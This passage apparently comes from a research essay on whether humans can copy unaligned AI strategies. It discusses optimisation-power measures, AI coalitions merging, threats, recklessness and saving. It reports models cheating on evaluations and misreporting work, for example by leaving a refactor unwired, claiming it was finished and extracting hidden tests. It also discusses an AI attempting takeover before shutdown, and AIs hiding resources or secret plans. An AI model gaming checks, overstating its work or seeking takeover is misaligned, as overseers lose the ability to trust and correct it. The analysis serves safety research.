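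He doesn't say how small the figure has to be, and a small figure can mislead. An AI that chose plans at random would score zero bits for every goal, so it would count as perfectly compatible even though it would be useless. The figure also depends on which goals are listed. If the company adds eight more measurable goals at which the AI scores 10 bits, the standard deviation falls from 3.5 to 2.1, although the AI is no better at promoting wellbeing.

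### Value-neutrality

An earlier proposal by Hubinger compares how much an AI achieves for each goal instead of how highly its plans rank. It applies to a procedure that can work towards any goal it is given. The procedure's gain for a goal is how well things are expected to go, by that goal's own standard, if it pursues the goal, minus how well they are expected to go if it does nothing. The procedure is value-neutral if the standard deviation of these gains across goals is small. For example, gains of 8 units for revenue and 2 for wellbeing have a standard deviation of 3, assuming both can be put into comparable units.

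Hubinger hoped that value-neutrality would help with plans that people can't understand, a problem Wei Dai had pressed Christiano on. If an AI could show that its way of finding strategies didn't favour some goals over others, its overseers could let it use a strategy without understanding the reasons for it. They would still have to check that the AI had the right goal.

One commenter objected that a deceptive AI might behave neutrally only while people were measuring it. Hubinger answered that the measure applies to the procedure inside the AI, not to its output, but he conceded that an AI could still deceive people this way if it cared about what happened after its current task. Shah doubted that anyone could cleanly separate an AI's procedure from its goal, or that a procedure could be neutral regardless of its surroundings. Hubinger agreed that some procedures work better for some values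 than for others, but he didn't think the problem was that bad.

Another commenter pointed out that a procedure can score badly on this measure because of facts about the world rather than a flaw in the procedure. No AI can build a perpetual motion machine, so even an excellent one gains nothing for someone who wants as many of them as possible. If the same AI gains 10 units for someone who wants paperclips, the standard deviation of the two gains is 5.

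Optimisation power avoids this problem for goals that are merely difficult, because it measures only how a plan compares with other plans. It doesn't work for impossible goals. If the goal is to build perpetual motion machines, for example, every plan produces none, so every quantilizer does as well as the AI and there is no smallest *q*. Hubinger solves this by considering only goals for which a smaller *q* always gives a better result.

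Using ranks has its own drawback, which is that they ignore how much each plan achieves. An AI might find the best of 1,024 plans for each of two goals, revenue and wellbeing. It would score 10 bits for each goal and count as perfectly compatible, but if none of the plans does much for wellbeing, revenue will still gain far more. So even a standard deviation of zero doesn't guarantee that each goal keeps its share of resources, which is what Christiano's assumption is about.

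### Objections to counting bits

The number of bits also depends on how likely each action would be if nobody were aiming at anything. Hubinger suggests setting these probabilities with a universal prior, which gives more weight to simpler ways of acting. Roughly, a way of acting is simple if a short computer program can produce it, and each extra bit in the program halves the weight given to that way of acting.

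This makes complicated goals appear to take more skill than they do, because a way of acting that serves a goal well usually has to contain a description of that goal. Suppose an AI pursues revenue and wellbeing equally well, but revenue takes 5 bits to describe and wellbeing takes 20. The AI might score 15 bits for revenue and 30 for wellbeing, a standard deviation of 7.5, only because wellbeing takes longer to describe. Subtracting the length of each description leaves 10 bits for each goal. Hubinger accepted a commenter's suggestion to correct for this.

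The universal prior can also give a lot of weight to an extremely complicated plan. One reader imagined a very simple universe in which somebody writes down a plan trillions of pages long and leaves it in a prominent place. A short program could simulate that universe and read out the plan, so the plan would count as simple, and an AI that used it would get little credit for finding it.

A more ordinary comparison, with plans that real companies have adopted, can also distort the result. Most of those plans already aim at revenue, so the AI would need great skill to reach the top 1% for revenue, but perhaps only moderate skill to reach the top 1% for wellbeing. Its ability to pursue the two goals would then look more equal than it is.

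An AI's resources also affect how many bits it scores. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay asked how this kind of intelligence differed from wealth and power, which also let people achieve unlikely things. Yudkowsky replied that he didn't equate intelligence with the number of bits in any one domain. But if a company gives its AI a larger budget for revenue than for wellbeing, the AI may score more bits for revenue without being any better at pursuing it. Another reader complained that the measure ignores how many attempts a result took. Two AI systems can both reach 10 bits even if one needs an hour and the other a year.

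A different proposal would also measure how easily people can redirect a system from one goal to another. Suppose one AI switches from pursuing revenue to pursuing wellbeing as soon as its owner asks, and another first needs a year of retraining. Under Hubinger's definition, the two training methods are equally compatible if both AIs end up with 10 bits for each goal. But the second AI's owner loses a year and could fall behind if rivals are growing quickly.

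Even without these problems, the definition would be hard to apply. Yudkowsky accepted that people can't calculate exact optimisation power for the vast majority of real problems. Ranking plans by their effect on wellbeing would require a good way to judge wellbeing, and an AI might be bad at promoting wellbeing in large part because people lack one.

### Evidence from recent AI systems

Current AI systems seem to be better at tasks whose results are easy to check. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* reports that leading models can move a large software project to another programming language in a week, but seem to struggle with original research from start to finish. It gives the standard explanation that developers train models on tasks a computer can score automatically, which favours progress where good and bad results are easy to tell apart.

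Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, published in April 2026, predicts that AI systems will be far better at software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and don't need many new ideas than at other tasks. It expects that by the end of the year, they will succeed half the time at fairly difficult tasks of this kind that would take a person years or decades.

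A commenter on the same essay thought that training on checkable results was only part of the explanation. These tasks are also easy to split among a large team whose members know little about the whole, and the commenter thought this mattered more for the longest tasks. If that's right, AI systems may do worst at goals that are hard to divide, which aren't necessarily the ones that are hard to measure.

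In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Ryan Greenblatt reports that when he worked with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, they often oversold their work, left out problems and claimed to have finished when they hadn't. This happened mostly on tasks that were large, difficult or hard to check. On some sets of very hard tasks, he saw Opus 4.6 cheat well over half the time.

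In one case, he asked Opus 4.5 to rewrite a program to change how it handled several jobs at once. The model wrote new versions of most of the program's functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests still passed because nothing they checked had changed. The model presented this as keeping the program compatible with older code, and only acknowledged that it hadn't done what he wanted when he asked directly.

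Greenblatt thinks the main cause is that training rewards work that looks good when graders can't easily tell whether it is good. In his experience, AI systems are improving faster at making their work look useful than at making it useful. Asking a second AI to review the work helps, but the first AI's description of the work sometimes misleads the reviewer too.

Greenblatt's evidence is mostly personal experience, and he says he uses AI on unusually hard tasks with little supervision. He also finds it difficult to tell whether a model couldn't do something or wasn't really trying. Both would count as low optimisation power under Hubinger's definition, which is based only on results, but a developer would need to know the difference to fix the problem. Greenblatt gave about a 70% chance that the behaviour he described would become much less of a problem within a year on work like his. But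 he thought it very likely that something similar would persist on tasks where even experts often disagree about the answer.

Checking can also fail when a computer does the scoring. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, tried to measure how long a software task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could handle. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, then estimated the task length at which the model would succeed half the time.

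GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test or using methods the task forbids. In one task, the model's trial submissions included code designed to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. METR's estimate therefore depends on how one treats these attempts.

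| How METR treats cheating | Length of task completed half the time | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Based on other evidence, it believed the model was not far ahead of its competitors in software and research, so the highest estimate is probably a poor measure of what the model can do. METR also thinks the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

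The results show that an AI can be better at getting a high score than at doing the task as intended. This supports Hubinger's worry that the easily measured version of a goal will prevail over the intended one. But the results are only a weak test of his definition, because they compare three ways of scoring the same model on software tasks, not its success at a range of goals. The hours also can't be converted into bits, since an estimate 24 times as long doesn't mean that the model ranks 24 times as high among possible plans.

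A more direct test could start with a thousand plans from a weaker AI for each of several goals. Experts would rank those plans together with new ones from the AI under test, and the position of its plans in each ranking would give a rough score in bits for that goal. For revenue, the experts could try the plans and count the money. For public wellbeing, they would have to rely much more on judgement, so an AI skilled at making its plans look good could score too highly. The test would then make the AI seem more even-handed across goals than it was.

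## Does copying depend on how many others share your goals?

Even if AI served every goal equally well, some goals would still have more supporters than others. This matters because many ways of gaining influence for a set of values involve helping other people who hold them. An employer can hire people who share her values, a company can trade with firms it agrees with, and a voter can help elect a like-minded candidate. They need not become richer or more powerful themselves, because the people they help can use the added money or power to promote those values.

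Christiano thinks people can copy such a strategy only if their values are at least as common as those of the person they are copying. A majority can therefore copy it from a minority, but not the other way round.

### Favouring allies

Suppose a movement has 10% of the population and 10% of all influence. Each year, everybody passes on a tenth of their influence by retiring, awarding contracts and so on. If members pass theirs only to other members, while everyone else chooses recipients without regard to their values, the movement keeps all its influence and receives a tenth of what the others pass on. Its share rises to 10.9% in the first year and exceeds half in the 59th, even if it never gains a member.

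Everyone else can prevent this by favouring one another too, and they have more people to choose from. The best of 10 randomly chosen applicants is better, on average, than about 91% of all applicants, while the best of 90 is better than about 99%. An employer who hires only members of the movement therefore gives up more skill than one who hires only outsiders.

In an election, a minority can copy the majority's strategy and still get nothing. If 60% of voters back one candidate for president, that candidate wins, even if the other 40% all back the same rival.

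This seems to favour people in Christiano's example, since they hold 99% of the resources, but humans don't all share one set of values. Suppose copies of a single unaligned AI hold 10% of resources, and people hold the rest in thirty movements of 3% each that refuse to help one another. Each movement is smaller than the AI's bloc and can't match a strategy that depends on having many allies. People are a majority only to the extent that they will support each other against the AI. They have good reason to do so if the alternative is a universe full of paperclips, but less reason if the AI offers some of them a better deal than their human rivals do.

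Greater numbers may not help if the rules favour one side. Christiano gives the example of a parliament with obscure rules but doesn't specify a rule. A right to unlimited debate would fit, because a member who wants to keep the law as it is can talk until a bill runs out of time, while a member who wants to change the law gains nothing from the same right.

### Why united AI systems may be more efficient

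Wei Dai worried that AI systems could work together in ways that people can't. *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (Dai, 2019) began with what limits the size of companies. In many industries, large firms have an advantage because they can spread fixed costs over more sales. But the cost of coordinating employees rises faster than their number, because they have their own aims and the firm has to monitor them, reward them and settle their disputes. At some point these costs cancel the advantages of size.

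AGI usually means an AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can. Dai argued that a company would avoid almost all the costs that come from differences in values if its workers were all copies of one AGI that served the chief executive. One copy could ask another what it knew and expect an honest answer. This would work even if the copies had no explicit goal, as long as they all served the same person.

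Rohin Shah found the argument compelling but thought it left out the difficulty of communication. When he worked at large companies, his aims hadn't conflicted with theirs, but their plans were too large and complex for him to understand easily. Dai replied that a company of loyal workers could run its divisions almost like separate firms, with a chief executive who stepped in only when cooperation would be worthwhile. Shah came to agree that conflicting interests were the larger problem. Dai still had some doubts, partly because the economist Robin Hanson had said that even people with perfectly matched values can coordinate badly. He also acknowledged that many intellectuals had once expected, from theory alone, that central planning would outperform free markets.

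AI systems with different goals might cooperate by merging. *trade or merge?* (Dai, 2008) compares them with two companies that want to work together. The companies have to bargain and enforce contracts if they trade, or keep managers from serving themselves if they merge. But an AI that wants paperclips and one that wants staples could build a third AI that values both in agreed proportions, then give it everything they own. They would need to check the new AI's goals only once, while building it.

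Dai later gave an example of how much enforcement matters. Country A has a 90% chance of conquering country B in a war that would cost each side a trillion dollars. Both would save money by rolling a ten-sided die instead, with A taking over B on nine of the ten numbers. But if nobody can enforce the result, A can attack anyway after losing the roll, which raises B's risk of conquest to 99%. Merging would solve this problem for AI systems, because neither original system would keep any resources to break the agreement with.

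Merging is more speculative than making copies. An AI's goals may be so entangled with the rest of its neural network that nobody can separate them and combine them with another's. The two systems would also have to agree on how much weight to give each goal. And an AI that can copy itself anywhere may be able to break a promise and escape punishment more easily than a person can, for instance by hiding some of its resources before the merger.

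### What a gain from merging would do to people's share

If unaligned AI systems hold 10% of all resources and become 50% more efficient by merging, their 10 units out of every 100 do the work of 15. People still have 90 units, so the AI systems' effective share is 15 out of 105, or about 14%.

Dividing people into groups the same size as the AI coalition doesn't remove this advantage. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* describes a hypothetical investment fund with $900,000 that splits into nine funds, each the same size as a rival with $100,000. If the rival's staff are all copies of one loyal AI, while the partners in each of the nine funds disagree about what the money is for, those partners may know exactly how the rival works and still be unable to match it.

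Christiano credited this problem to Dai and didn't expect it to be a big one. He argued that two things limit the damage: how much efficiency a large coalition gains and how well people can govern jointly held resources. The table applies his argument to the 10% example.

| Efficiency the AI systems gain by merging | Their share if people gain nothing | Their share if people gain half as much |
|---|---|---|
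| 25% | 12.2% | 11.0% |
| 50% | 14.3% | 11.8% |
| 100% | 18.2% | 12.9% |
| 900% | 52.6% | 16.8% |

If people always gain half as much as the AI systems do, the AI share stays below about 18.2% however large the gain is. If people gain nothing, no such limit applies. Good governance therefore matters most when the gains from merging are very large.

These figures assume that merging raises efficiency only once. If it raised the AI systems' growth rate instead, the systems could eventually overtake people, as they could if people faced an alignment tax every year.

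### Whether human governance could keep up

One of Christiano's suggestions is a lottery in which a thousand people with equal resources put everything they own into a pool and draw one name. The winner could then run the whole pool with copies of a single aligned AI, which is the kind of organisation Dai described. Nobody's expected share changes, since each person exchanges a thousandth of the pool for a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting all of it.

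But 999 of the thousand end up with nothing, which few people would accept if they needed their savings to live on. Christiano's answer was to build up the pool first and hold the draw later. Before any of them knew who would win, the members could become wiser and bargain over how to use the resources. They might agree, for example, that the winner must support everyone else.

He also suggested that people could divide the proceeds of a joint project fairly and then negotiate over what to do with them, or give members votes to block certain uses. He thought many of these arrangements would work much better among people who have reasonably similar preferences or trust each other not to make threats.

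History gives some support to both sides. *Whence Scale Diseconomies?* describes central coordination as typically slow, expensive and prone to error, and cites a failed attempt at a global climate treaty. But it also says organisational innovations made larger firms and governments possible. Those innovations took centuries, so similar ones would probably come too late if people had only a few years to match a united AI coalition.

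People might also find it hard to use AI to speed this up. In *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai argued that a corrigible AI (one that people can switch off or change) seemingly couldn't merge with one that wasn't corrigible, or that was corrigible in a different way. This control makes an AI safe for its owners, but if they can use it at any time, the AI's partners can't be sure that it will keep its side of a bargain.

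Several human groups could avoid this by giving a board they choose together the power to correct a shared AI. They would then have another governance problem, because they would have to agree on who sits on the board and what happens when its members disagree.

Dai's argument about size applies to aligned AI as well as unaligned AI, because a person or a small, close-knit group with many copies of an aligned AI could benefit in the same way. Dai expected some countries to see this and put all their productive resources under one AGI, perhaps one loyal to a single leader. Human groups might therefore match a united AI coalition by giving power to very few people. Humans would still control the resources, but most people might have no more say over them than if an unaligned AI had won.

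### Goals that are easier to sell

A minority can also grow by winning people over. Christiano calls this problem asymmetric persuasion and credits Dai with drawing attention to it. In his example, people are more easily persuaded to adopt a simple ideology, such as making the universe as complex as possible, than subtler values, so the ideology's supporters can gain influence through persuasion. Their opponents can buy as much advertising and train equally good speakers, but they can't copy the message without giving up their own values.

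A large majority gives little protection against a lasting difference of this kind. Suppose the ideology starts with 10% of the population and wins over 2% of its opponents each year, while they win back 1% of its supporters. It will have half the population after about 40 years and will eventually settle at two thirds, where the number of people joining each year equals the number leaving. It would settle at the same level if it had started with 1%.

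Christiano thought this was ultimately more important than the danger that someone might manipulate the people an aligned AI serves, because it matters even before powerful AI exists. But he had mixed feelings about it, since he approves of some kinds of argument and deliberation. If people adopt a view because they have understood good reasons for it, its spread may be progress. He wouldn't feel the same if someone had used brute-force search to find words that would convert people to maximising complexity. People can't tell these cases apart by counting converts, so they need another way to judge whether they have learned something or merely given in.

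### Stopping a strategy instead of copying it

As Christiano pointed out, a majority can often stop a minority's strategy. For example, people could forbid AI systems to merge, tax what they gain by merging, or shut down those that do.

In the example where merging makes AI systems 50% more efficient, a tax would be better for people than a ban. A ban leaves people with 90 of 100 units. If people let the AI systems merge and tax their resulting 15 units at 30%, people have 94.5 of 105 units, which is the same 90% share of a larger total. The AI systems would still have a reason to merge, because they keep 10.5 units after the tax, compared with 10 without merging.

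To do any of this, people have to notice what the AI systems are doing, agree on a response and enforce it in time. Noticing may be difficult if the AI systems are united. Human conspiracies often fail because a member talks. A reader of Dai's essay quoted Nick Bostrom's point that an AI with perfectly loyal parts would have no disgruntled employees for its rivals to bribe, so it could more easily carry out long-term secret plans. Without informants, people might have to look for other signs, such as unexplained transfers of money or computing power.

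Shah and Dai disagreed about whether people would agree to act. Shah expected existing laws to keep companies from becoming too powerful, and thought the greater danger was a government that its people no longer controlled. Dai replied that such laws exist partly because monopolies make an economy less efficient. If AI removed most of that inefficiency, a country that kept the laws would fall behind one that dropped them. Shah asked what would make a less efficient country disappear if nobody attacked it. Dai answered that it could survive but would have less and less influence over the future.

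Dai's argument holds even if some countries keep their laws. Carl Shulman, whom Dai quoted, had considered a similar problem with groups of computer-emulated human minds that sacrifice themselves for a common purpose. He argued that if the economy doubled every few weeks, a country that allowed such groups could quickly become more powerful than all those that banned them. A ban would therefore need support from nearly every country that could build the systems, including those that expected to gain most from breaking it.

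AI systems might have little interest in upholding the law. Hanson hoped they would settle their disputes under the same laws that protect people's property, so that people could live on their savings like retirees in a foreign country. *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* questions this, because merged AI systems would not need laws to keep the peace among themselves. People would then have to enforce their property rights from outside.

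Shulman suggested that regulators trying to prevent such groups could struggle to control them without emulated police officers, who might themselves have to form such a group to keep their values stable. People who used a united force of AI systems to police other AI systems would need to be very sure that it was loyal to them.

Delay could make even a good agreement useless. If merged AI systems start with 10% of all resources and double them every year, while people double theirs every two years, the AI systems would hold about 78% of the total by the time a treaty took effect after ten years of negotiation.

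## Which strategies are closed to agents that protect people or accept limits?

People and their AI systems would have to avoid some strategies even if they were united and had plenty of time. For example, an unaligned AI could release a deadly virus. If an AI that works for people did the same, the virus would kill those people and leave the rival's computers running. Better alignment methods can't remove this handicap, because it comes from caring about people.

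### Attacks on people's lives and judgement

A rival can attack an agent through anything the agent has to protect. An AI that wants paperclips needs computers, but no particular one, and it can keep copies of itself in several places. An agent that protects people is easier to attack this way because people can't be backed up. If the two had equal resources, both could make a virus that kills people, but only the paperclip AI would have a use for it.

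People could isolate themselves in sealed shelters with their own air and food. The number of people to protect would stay roughly the same while the economy grew, so sheltering them would take a shrinking share of people's resources. If it took a tenth today, it would take about 0.6% after those resources had grown 16-fold. The danger is greatest early on, before people can afford the shelters or have had time to build them. Many people would also refuse to live in one.

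A more extreme response is to store people, perhaps as preserved bodies or detailed records of their brains, and revive them when the contest is over. Until then, an aligned AI would have nobody to feed or keep healthy, and could copy much more of what its rival did. But nobody knows how to revive a stored person, and the store would be an obvious target.

Machines are vulnerable too because they depend on power stations, chip factories and, for now, the people who run them. A virus that killed most of those workers would soon stop the computers. This gives an unaligned AI a strong reason not to attack, but only until robots can do the workers' jobs. After that, people could still threaten its infrastructure, but the AI could rebuild what it lost.

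A rival can also leave people alive and persuade them to give their resources away. People are still working out what they want, so they have to stay open to arguments, including dishonest ones. No argument should change the goal of an AI built only to make paperclips, although someone might mislead it about the facts or tamper with its software. An AI that protects people could read every message first and pass on only the honest ones, but that would give it a great deal of control over what they believed.

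Wei Dai described an attack that would work against an AI that adopts other agents' beliefs on questions people can't settle, much as Taylor's AI does when it buys solar panels for an undecided user. The attacker looks for a claim that, if true, would make the attacker likely to win a future war. It acts as though it believed the claim, waits for the other AI to do the same, and then offers a peace settlement on terms very favourable to itself.

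Christiano wasn't sure he understood the attack, but he repeated that he didn't expect an aligned AI to copy what it observed. Taylor's rule would also limit the damage, because it weights beliefs by spending. An attacker responsible for 1% of all spending could shift the combined belief by at most one percentage point.

### Threats to destroy everything

Suppose agents with 1% of all power can destroy everything, and threaten to do it unless they get half. Those who hold the other 99% would keep half if they gave in, but would be left with nothing if they refused and the agents carried out the threat.

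The majority can't gain much by making the same threat. If the minority cares only about its expected share, demanding half is worth the risk whenever its chance of success is above 2%, because it risks only its 1%. A majority that threatened to destroy everything unless it got the last 1% would need a chance of success above 99%. Splitting into 99 groups doesn't help the majority either, because a hundred groups can't each have half.

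An agent's bargaining power depends on what each side cares about as well as how much it owns. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay on whether groups with different values could reach a very good future through trade, gives the example of Bob, who cares about animals, and Alice, who doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat a lot of animals unless Bob hands over resources. The same threat wouldn't work on Alice, because she wouldn't mind. Whether or not Bob gives in, he will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without her.

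Some standard theories of bargaining reward such threats. Diffractor's post *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* examines one, the CoCo ("cooperative-competitive") value. Each side chooses what it will do if talks fail, and these choices determine a fallback result. The two sides then agree on whatever produces the largest total payoff and split the improvement over the fallback equally.

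If the largest total is *S* and the fallback gives the two sides *a* and *b*, the first side gets (*S* + *a* − *b*)/2. So a new way of hurting the other side by $1,000 raises the first side's settlement by $500, even if nobody uses it.

In the contest between the 1% and the 99%, the formula gives the minority the half it demands. If the total is 100 and each side's fallback is to keep what it has, the settlement is 1 and 99. If the minority's fallback is to destroy everything, both fallbacks are zero and each side gets 50. The majority can't improve its share by making the same threat, because both fallbacks are already zero.

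### Can the majority refuse to give in?

An AI that wants paperclips gains nothing from a ruined universe. It threatens to destroy everything only because it expects the majority to give in, so the majority could decide never to give in. Diffractor proposed a similar bargaining rule, which counts a fallback only if each side would actually choose it when talks failed, given what the other side would do. The paperclip AI would rather keep its 1% than destroy everything, so the settlement returns to 1% for the AI and 99% for the majority.

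One reader objected that an agent can choose its policy in advance. In the game of chicken, a driver can decide never to swerve, and the other driver has to take that seriously. An AI could likewise bind itself to carry out its threat. The reader also pointed out that Diffractor's rule gives agents a reason to change their preferences before they bargain. For instance, an AI could replace itself with a successor that really would prefer destruction to getting only 1%. Diffractor didn't claim to have solved the problem, and noted that many fallbacks can satisfy the rule, with no obvious way to choose between them.

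The majority can also commit to refusing, and if the minority learns this in time, it has little reason to threaten. But if each side commits before it learns what the other has done, the minority demands payment, the majority refuses, and everything is destroyed.

Whether refusal is worth that risk depends on what people want. If they care only about their expected share, they should refuse unless the minority is more than about 49% likely to carry out the threat. But if they think half the universe would be 95% as good as nearly all of it, since either would be enough for everyone to live well, they should give in if the chance is above 5%. People who are easily satisfied are therefore easier to extort than an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible.

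Even a small threat can do harm when someone refuses it. Alice might announce that she will spend $100 on adverts attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. If Bob's AI agent refuses and she goes ahead, she wastes her money and his business suffers. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to introduce a way of avoiding the harm to Bob. He tells his agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on the adverts. She can then threaten to burn the money instead, which costs her the same and is just as likely to work, but Bob loses nothing if his agent refuses.

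Oesterheld and colleagues tried four ways of giving language models such a goal and tested them on 101 scenarios. Instructing a model to adopt the goal worked much worse than training it on examples or using a three-step procedure. In that procedure, the model uses separate prompts to check whether a scenario contains a threat to burn money, translate it into an ordinary threat, and respond to the translation. The last prompt doesn't mention the new goal, so the model can't refuse on the grounds that the threat is harmless. This procedure also had the fewest side effects on other tasks. The models only had to choose whether to give in, which is far simpler than a real negotiation.

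Alice has to believe that the agent cares equally about both outcomes, or she will go back to threatening adverts. The method also preserves her chance of getting what she demands, so in the larger contest it could save people from destruction, but they could still have to hand over half of everything.

A law against threats could protect them from both. Forethought doubts that all the parties would accept such a law or that it would last, though it says it hasn't studied the problem in depth. Little has been published about threats, partly because learning about them can make people more likely to use them. The majority's safest course is probably to stop small groups from gaining the power to destroy everything, so that they can't threaten to use it.

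### Accepting a risk of ruin

An agent can gain an advantage without threatening anybody if it is willing to take risks that others won't. Dai illustrates this with a game between players A and B in which only one can win. The winner gets 3 points. A still gets 2 points if B wins, but B gets nothing if A wins. If both lose, neither gets anything.

A moves first and can press a button, pass or surrender. If A presses the button, there is a 60% chance that A wins and a 40% chance that both lose. If A passes, B has the same three options, and pressing the button now gives B the 60% chance of winning. If both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning.

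B would press the button, because pressing is worth 1.8 points on average and passing is worth 1.5. A can work this out in advance, so it expects only 1.2 points from passing, compared with 1.8 from pressing and 2 from surrendering. A therefore surrenders, and B wins without taking any risk.

A had the same button and could have pressed it first. It didn't, because it partly cares about what happens if B wins and so has more to lose from a disaster. A would do better still if it could use the threat of pressing the button to make B promise to pass, since an even chance of winning is worth 2.5 points to A. But B has no reason to believe the threat, because A would rather surrender than carry it out.

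Recklessness is also hard for many groups to copy because each group that copies it adds to the total risk. Suppose each of Christiano's hundred groups can use a technology that makes it much richer but has a 1% chance of destroying everything. If only the unaligned AI uses it, the chance of disaster is 1%. If the other 99 groups also use it and the risks are independent, the chance rises to 63%.

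An AI that expects its developer to shut it down has even less to lose. According to *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, it may make sense for such an AI to attempt a takeover that will probably fail, if the alternative is certain defeat. Acting this early could help people, though, because the first AI systems to try might be too weak to succeed.

Christiano didn't think recklessness was a big problem, because it seems much easier to cause extinction on purpose than by accident. He reasoned that a world that can stop deliberate attempts should be able to prevent most accidents too. Dai answered that deliberate attempts should then be on the list of failures, since some people might build an AI to kill everyone to end suffering. Christiano agreed that people who want a barren universe have an advantage. His argument about accidents also doesn't cover Dai's game, in which the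 cautious player loses even though no accident happens.

### Methods that people refuse to use

Some people won't lie, use force or cause suffering even if they would lose without it. How much they give up depends partly on how strict they are. Someone who merely dislikes lying may copy a dishonest rival when enough is at stake, but someone who thinks lying is always wrong can't. People with good values may also be less willing to make threats, and Forethought warns that they could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat.

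Dai suggested that the best way to gain resources might involve a lot of suffering, for instance if the most efficient programs for some kinds of work are conscious and in pain. He added that an unaligned AI might choose a cruel method so that others couldn't copy it. Christiano replied that he wasn't sure whether this was possible.

A cruel method that works worse than the usual one would only slow the AI down. But suppose everyone now uses a method that yields 10 units a year, and the AI discovers two better ones: a harmless method that yields 12 and a cruel one that yields 11. If it uses the harmless method, others copy it and everybody gets 12. If it uses the cruel method, others don't copy it, so the AI gets one unit a year less than it could have, but it gets 11 while everybody else still gets 10.

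This works only if the others learn by watching. If their own AI systems are equally good at research, as Christiano assumes, they should find the harmless method and overtake the AI. Dai's first possibility, that every harmless method is worse, is more troubling because research wouldn't help.

Moral limits can also bring benefits that make up for the strategies they rule out. People prefer to lend to, trade with and share information with those they trust, so an honest AI may get better terms than a dishonest one. Honesty helps most when others can check for it, and hardly at all when liars never get caught. A majority could also ban cruel methods, but the ban might be very hard to enforce because inspectors would need to tell whether a program is suffering.

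### Spending on the present

An AI that cares only about the distant future can invest everything it has, while people also spend some of their wealth on eating, travelling and looking after their children. In Christiano's example, the AI owns 1 unit and people own 99. The AI invests its whole unit and people invest a tenth of what they own, or 9.9 units, so the AI makes about 9.2% of all investment.

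Christiano regards this as a one-time loss because he counts only people's preferences about the long run. People who care less about the long run make up a smaller part of that mixture from the start, but if all investments then grow at the same rate, the AI's share stays at 9.2%.

A one-time loss can still be large if people invest very little.

| Part of their resources that people invest | AI's share of all investment |
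|---|---|
| All | 1% |
| Half | 2.0% |
| A tenth | 9.2% |
| A hundredth | 50.3% |

Christiano also thought that a majority could recover some of the loss by taxing savers. If it takes half of everybody's savings and reinvests the money for all parties in proportion to what they originally owned, the AI's share falls from 9.2% to about 5.1%. But people who prefer to spend would have to vote to invest the proceeds, and the tax would also fall on the people who had saved the most.

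In the comments on Christiano's essay, Dai called the argument about a one-time advantage "too glib". People might conclude, after thinking carefully, that they should have given the long run much more weight. They would then have lost part of the future by mistake, rather than because they preferred to spend the money. Dai thought much of the universe's potential value could be lost this way.

He also wasn't sure the loss would happen only once, because people's values may not be consistent over time. Someone can sincerely plan to start saving next year, then make the same plan again every year. Suppose people start with 9.9 units invested and the AI starts with 1, and both investments grow at the same rate. If people give in and spend half of theirs every ten years, the AI has about 62% of the total after forty years.

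### How much depends on technology and how much on values

The table lists the five advantages in order, starting with the one that depends most on technology and least on differences in people's values.

| Advantage | What depends on technology | What depends on values |
|---|---|---|
| Human fragility | Whether protecting people costs much more than attacking them | Little, since anyone who cares about living people has this weakness |
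| Recklessness | How often useful technologies carry a risk of ruin | How much risk an agent will accept |
| Threats | Whether a small group can destroy a lot and prove that it would | How much each side minds the destruction, and how easily it is satisfied |
| Moral limits | Whether forbidden methods work better than permitted ones | Which methods people refuse to use, and how strictly |
| Saving | Very little | How much people care about the distant future |

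The order of the middle three is debatable. Technology could make threats much worse by making destruction easy, or much rarer by making weapons easy to detect. Good enough shelters or a reliable way of storing people could almost eliminate the disadvantage of being fragile. No invention would close the gap in saving, but people could close most of it by investing half of what they own instead of a tenth.

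## Does long competition favour goals that seek only growth?

An agent that invests everything may still plan to spend it eventually, whereas a rival that wanted only to grow would never have a reason to stop investing. In July 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave a talk on whether such rivals would win in the long run. He set aside the problem of alignment and assumed that AI systems did nearly all the work. Human values might still be competitive even though human workers wouldn't be, because AI systems could work on behalf of those values, much as a security guard works for parents who care about their children.

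Carlsmith worries that competition rewards power, which isn't the same as goodness. If competition went on long enough, joy, beauty and even consciousness might survive only where they helped somebody win, just as a very demanding employer gives staff only as much holiday as keeps them productive.

### Races that every party would rather avoid

Carlsmith separates two problems that he thinks people often confuse. In some contests, such as an arms race, everyone ends up worse off than necessary. An agreement would solve this, and every party has a reason to want one, though agreements are hard to reach. In other contests, one party's values give it a built-in advantage that it doesn't want to give up. Carlsmith counts only these contests as failures of the strategy-stealing assumption, and he considers them the harder problem.

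One of his examples of a race that everyone would rather avoid comes from an economic model of how civilisations might spread between the stars. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) supposes that colonists settle a star, build up resources there and then launch "seeds" towards other stars. Whoever reaches a star first keeps it, because property rights in unclaimed stars would be very hard to enforce against seeds travelling at a large fraction of the speed of light.

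Suppose a colony has resources *R* when it launches its seeds, each seed takes *C* to build, and *A* seeds have to set out for one to survive the journey. The colony can expect to found *R*/(*C* × *A*) new colonies. Travelling faster raises *C* or *A*, and leaving sooner reduces *R*. The front of the wave moves at the highest average speed at which this number is still at least one, because faster groups die out and slower groups eventually fall behind.

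This leaves colonists at the front with no resources to spare. If a colony has the resources to launch a thousand seeds and one in a thousand survives, it founds one new colony on average. Colonists who kept half their resources for their own enjoyment would launch 500 seeds and found an average of half a colony. After ten generations at that speed, they would have less than a thousandth as many colonies as they started with. They could survive by travelling more slowly, but would then fall behind the front.

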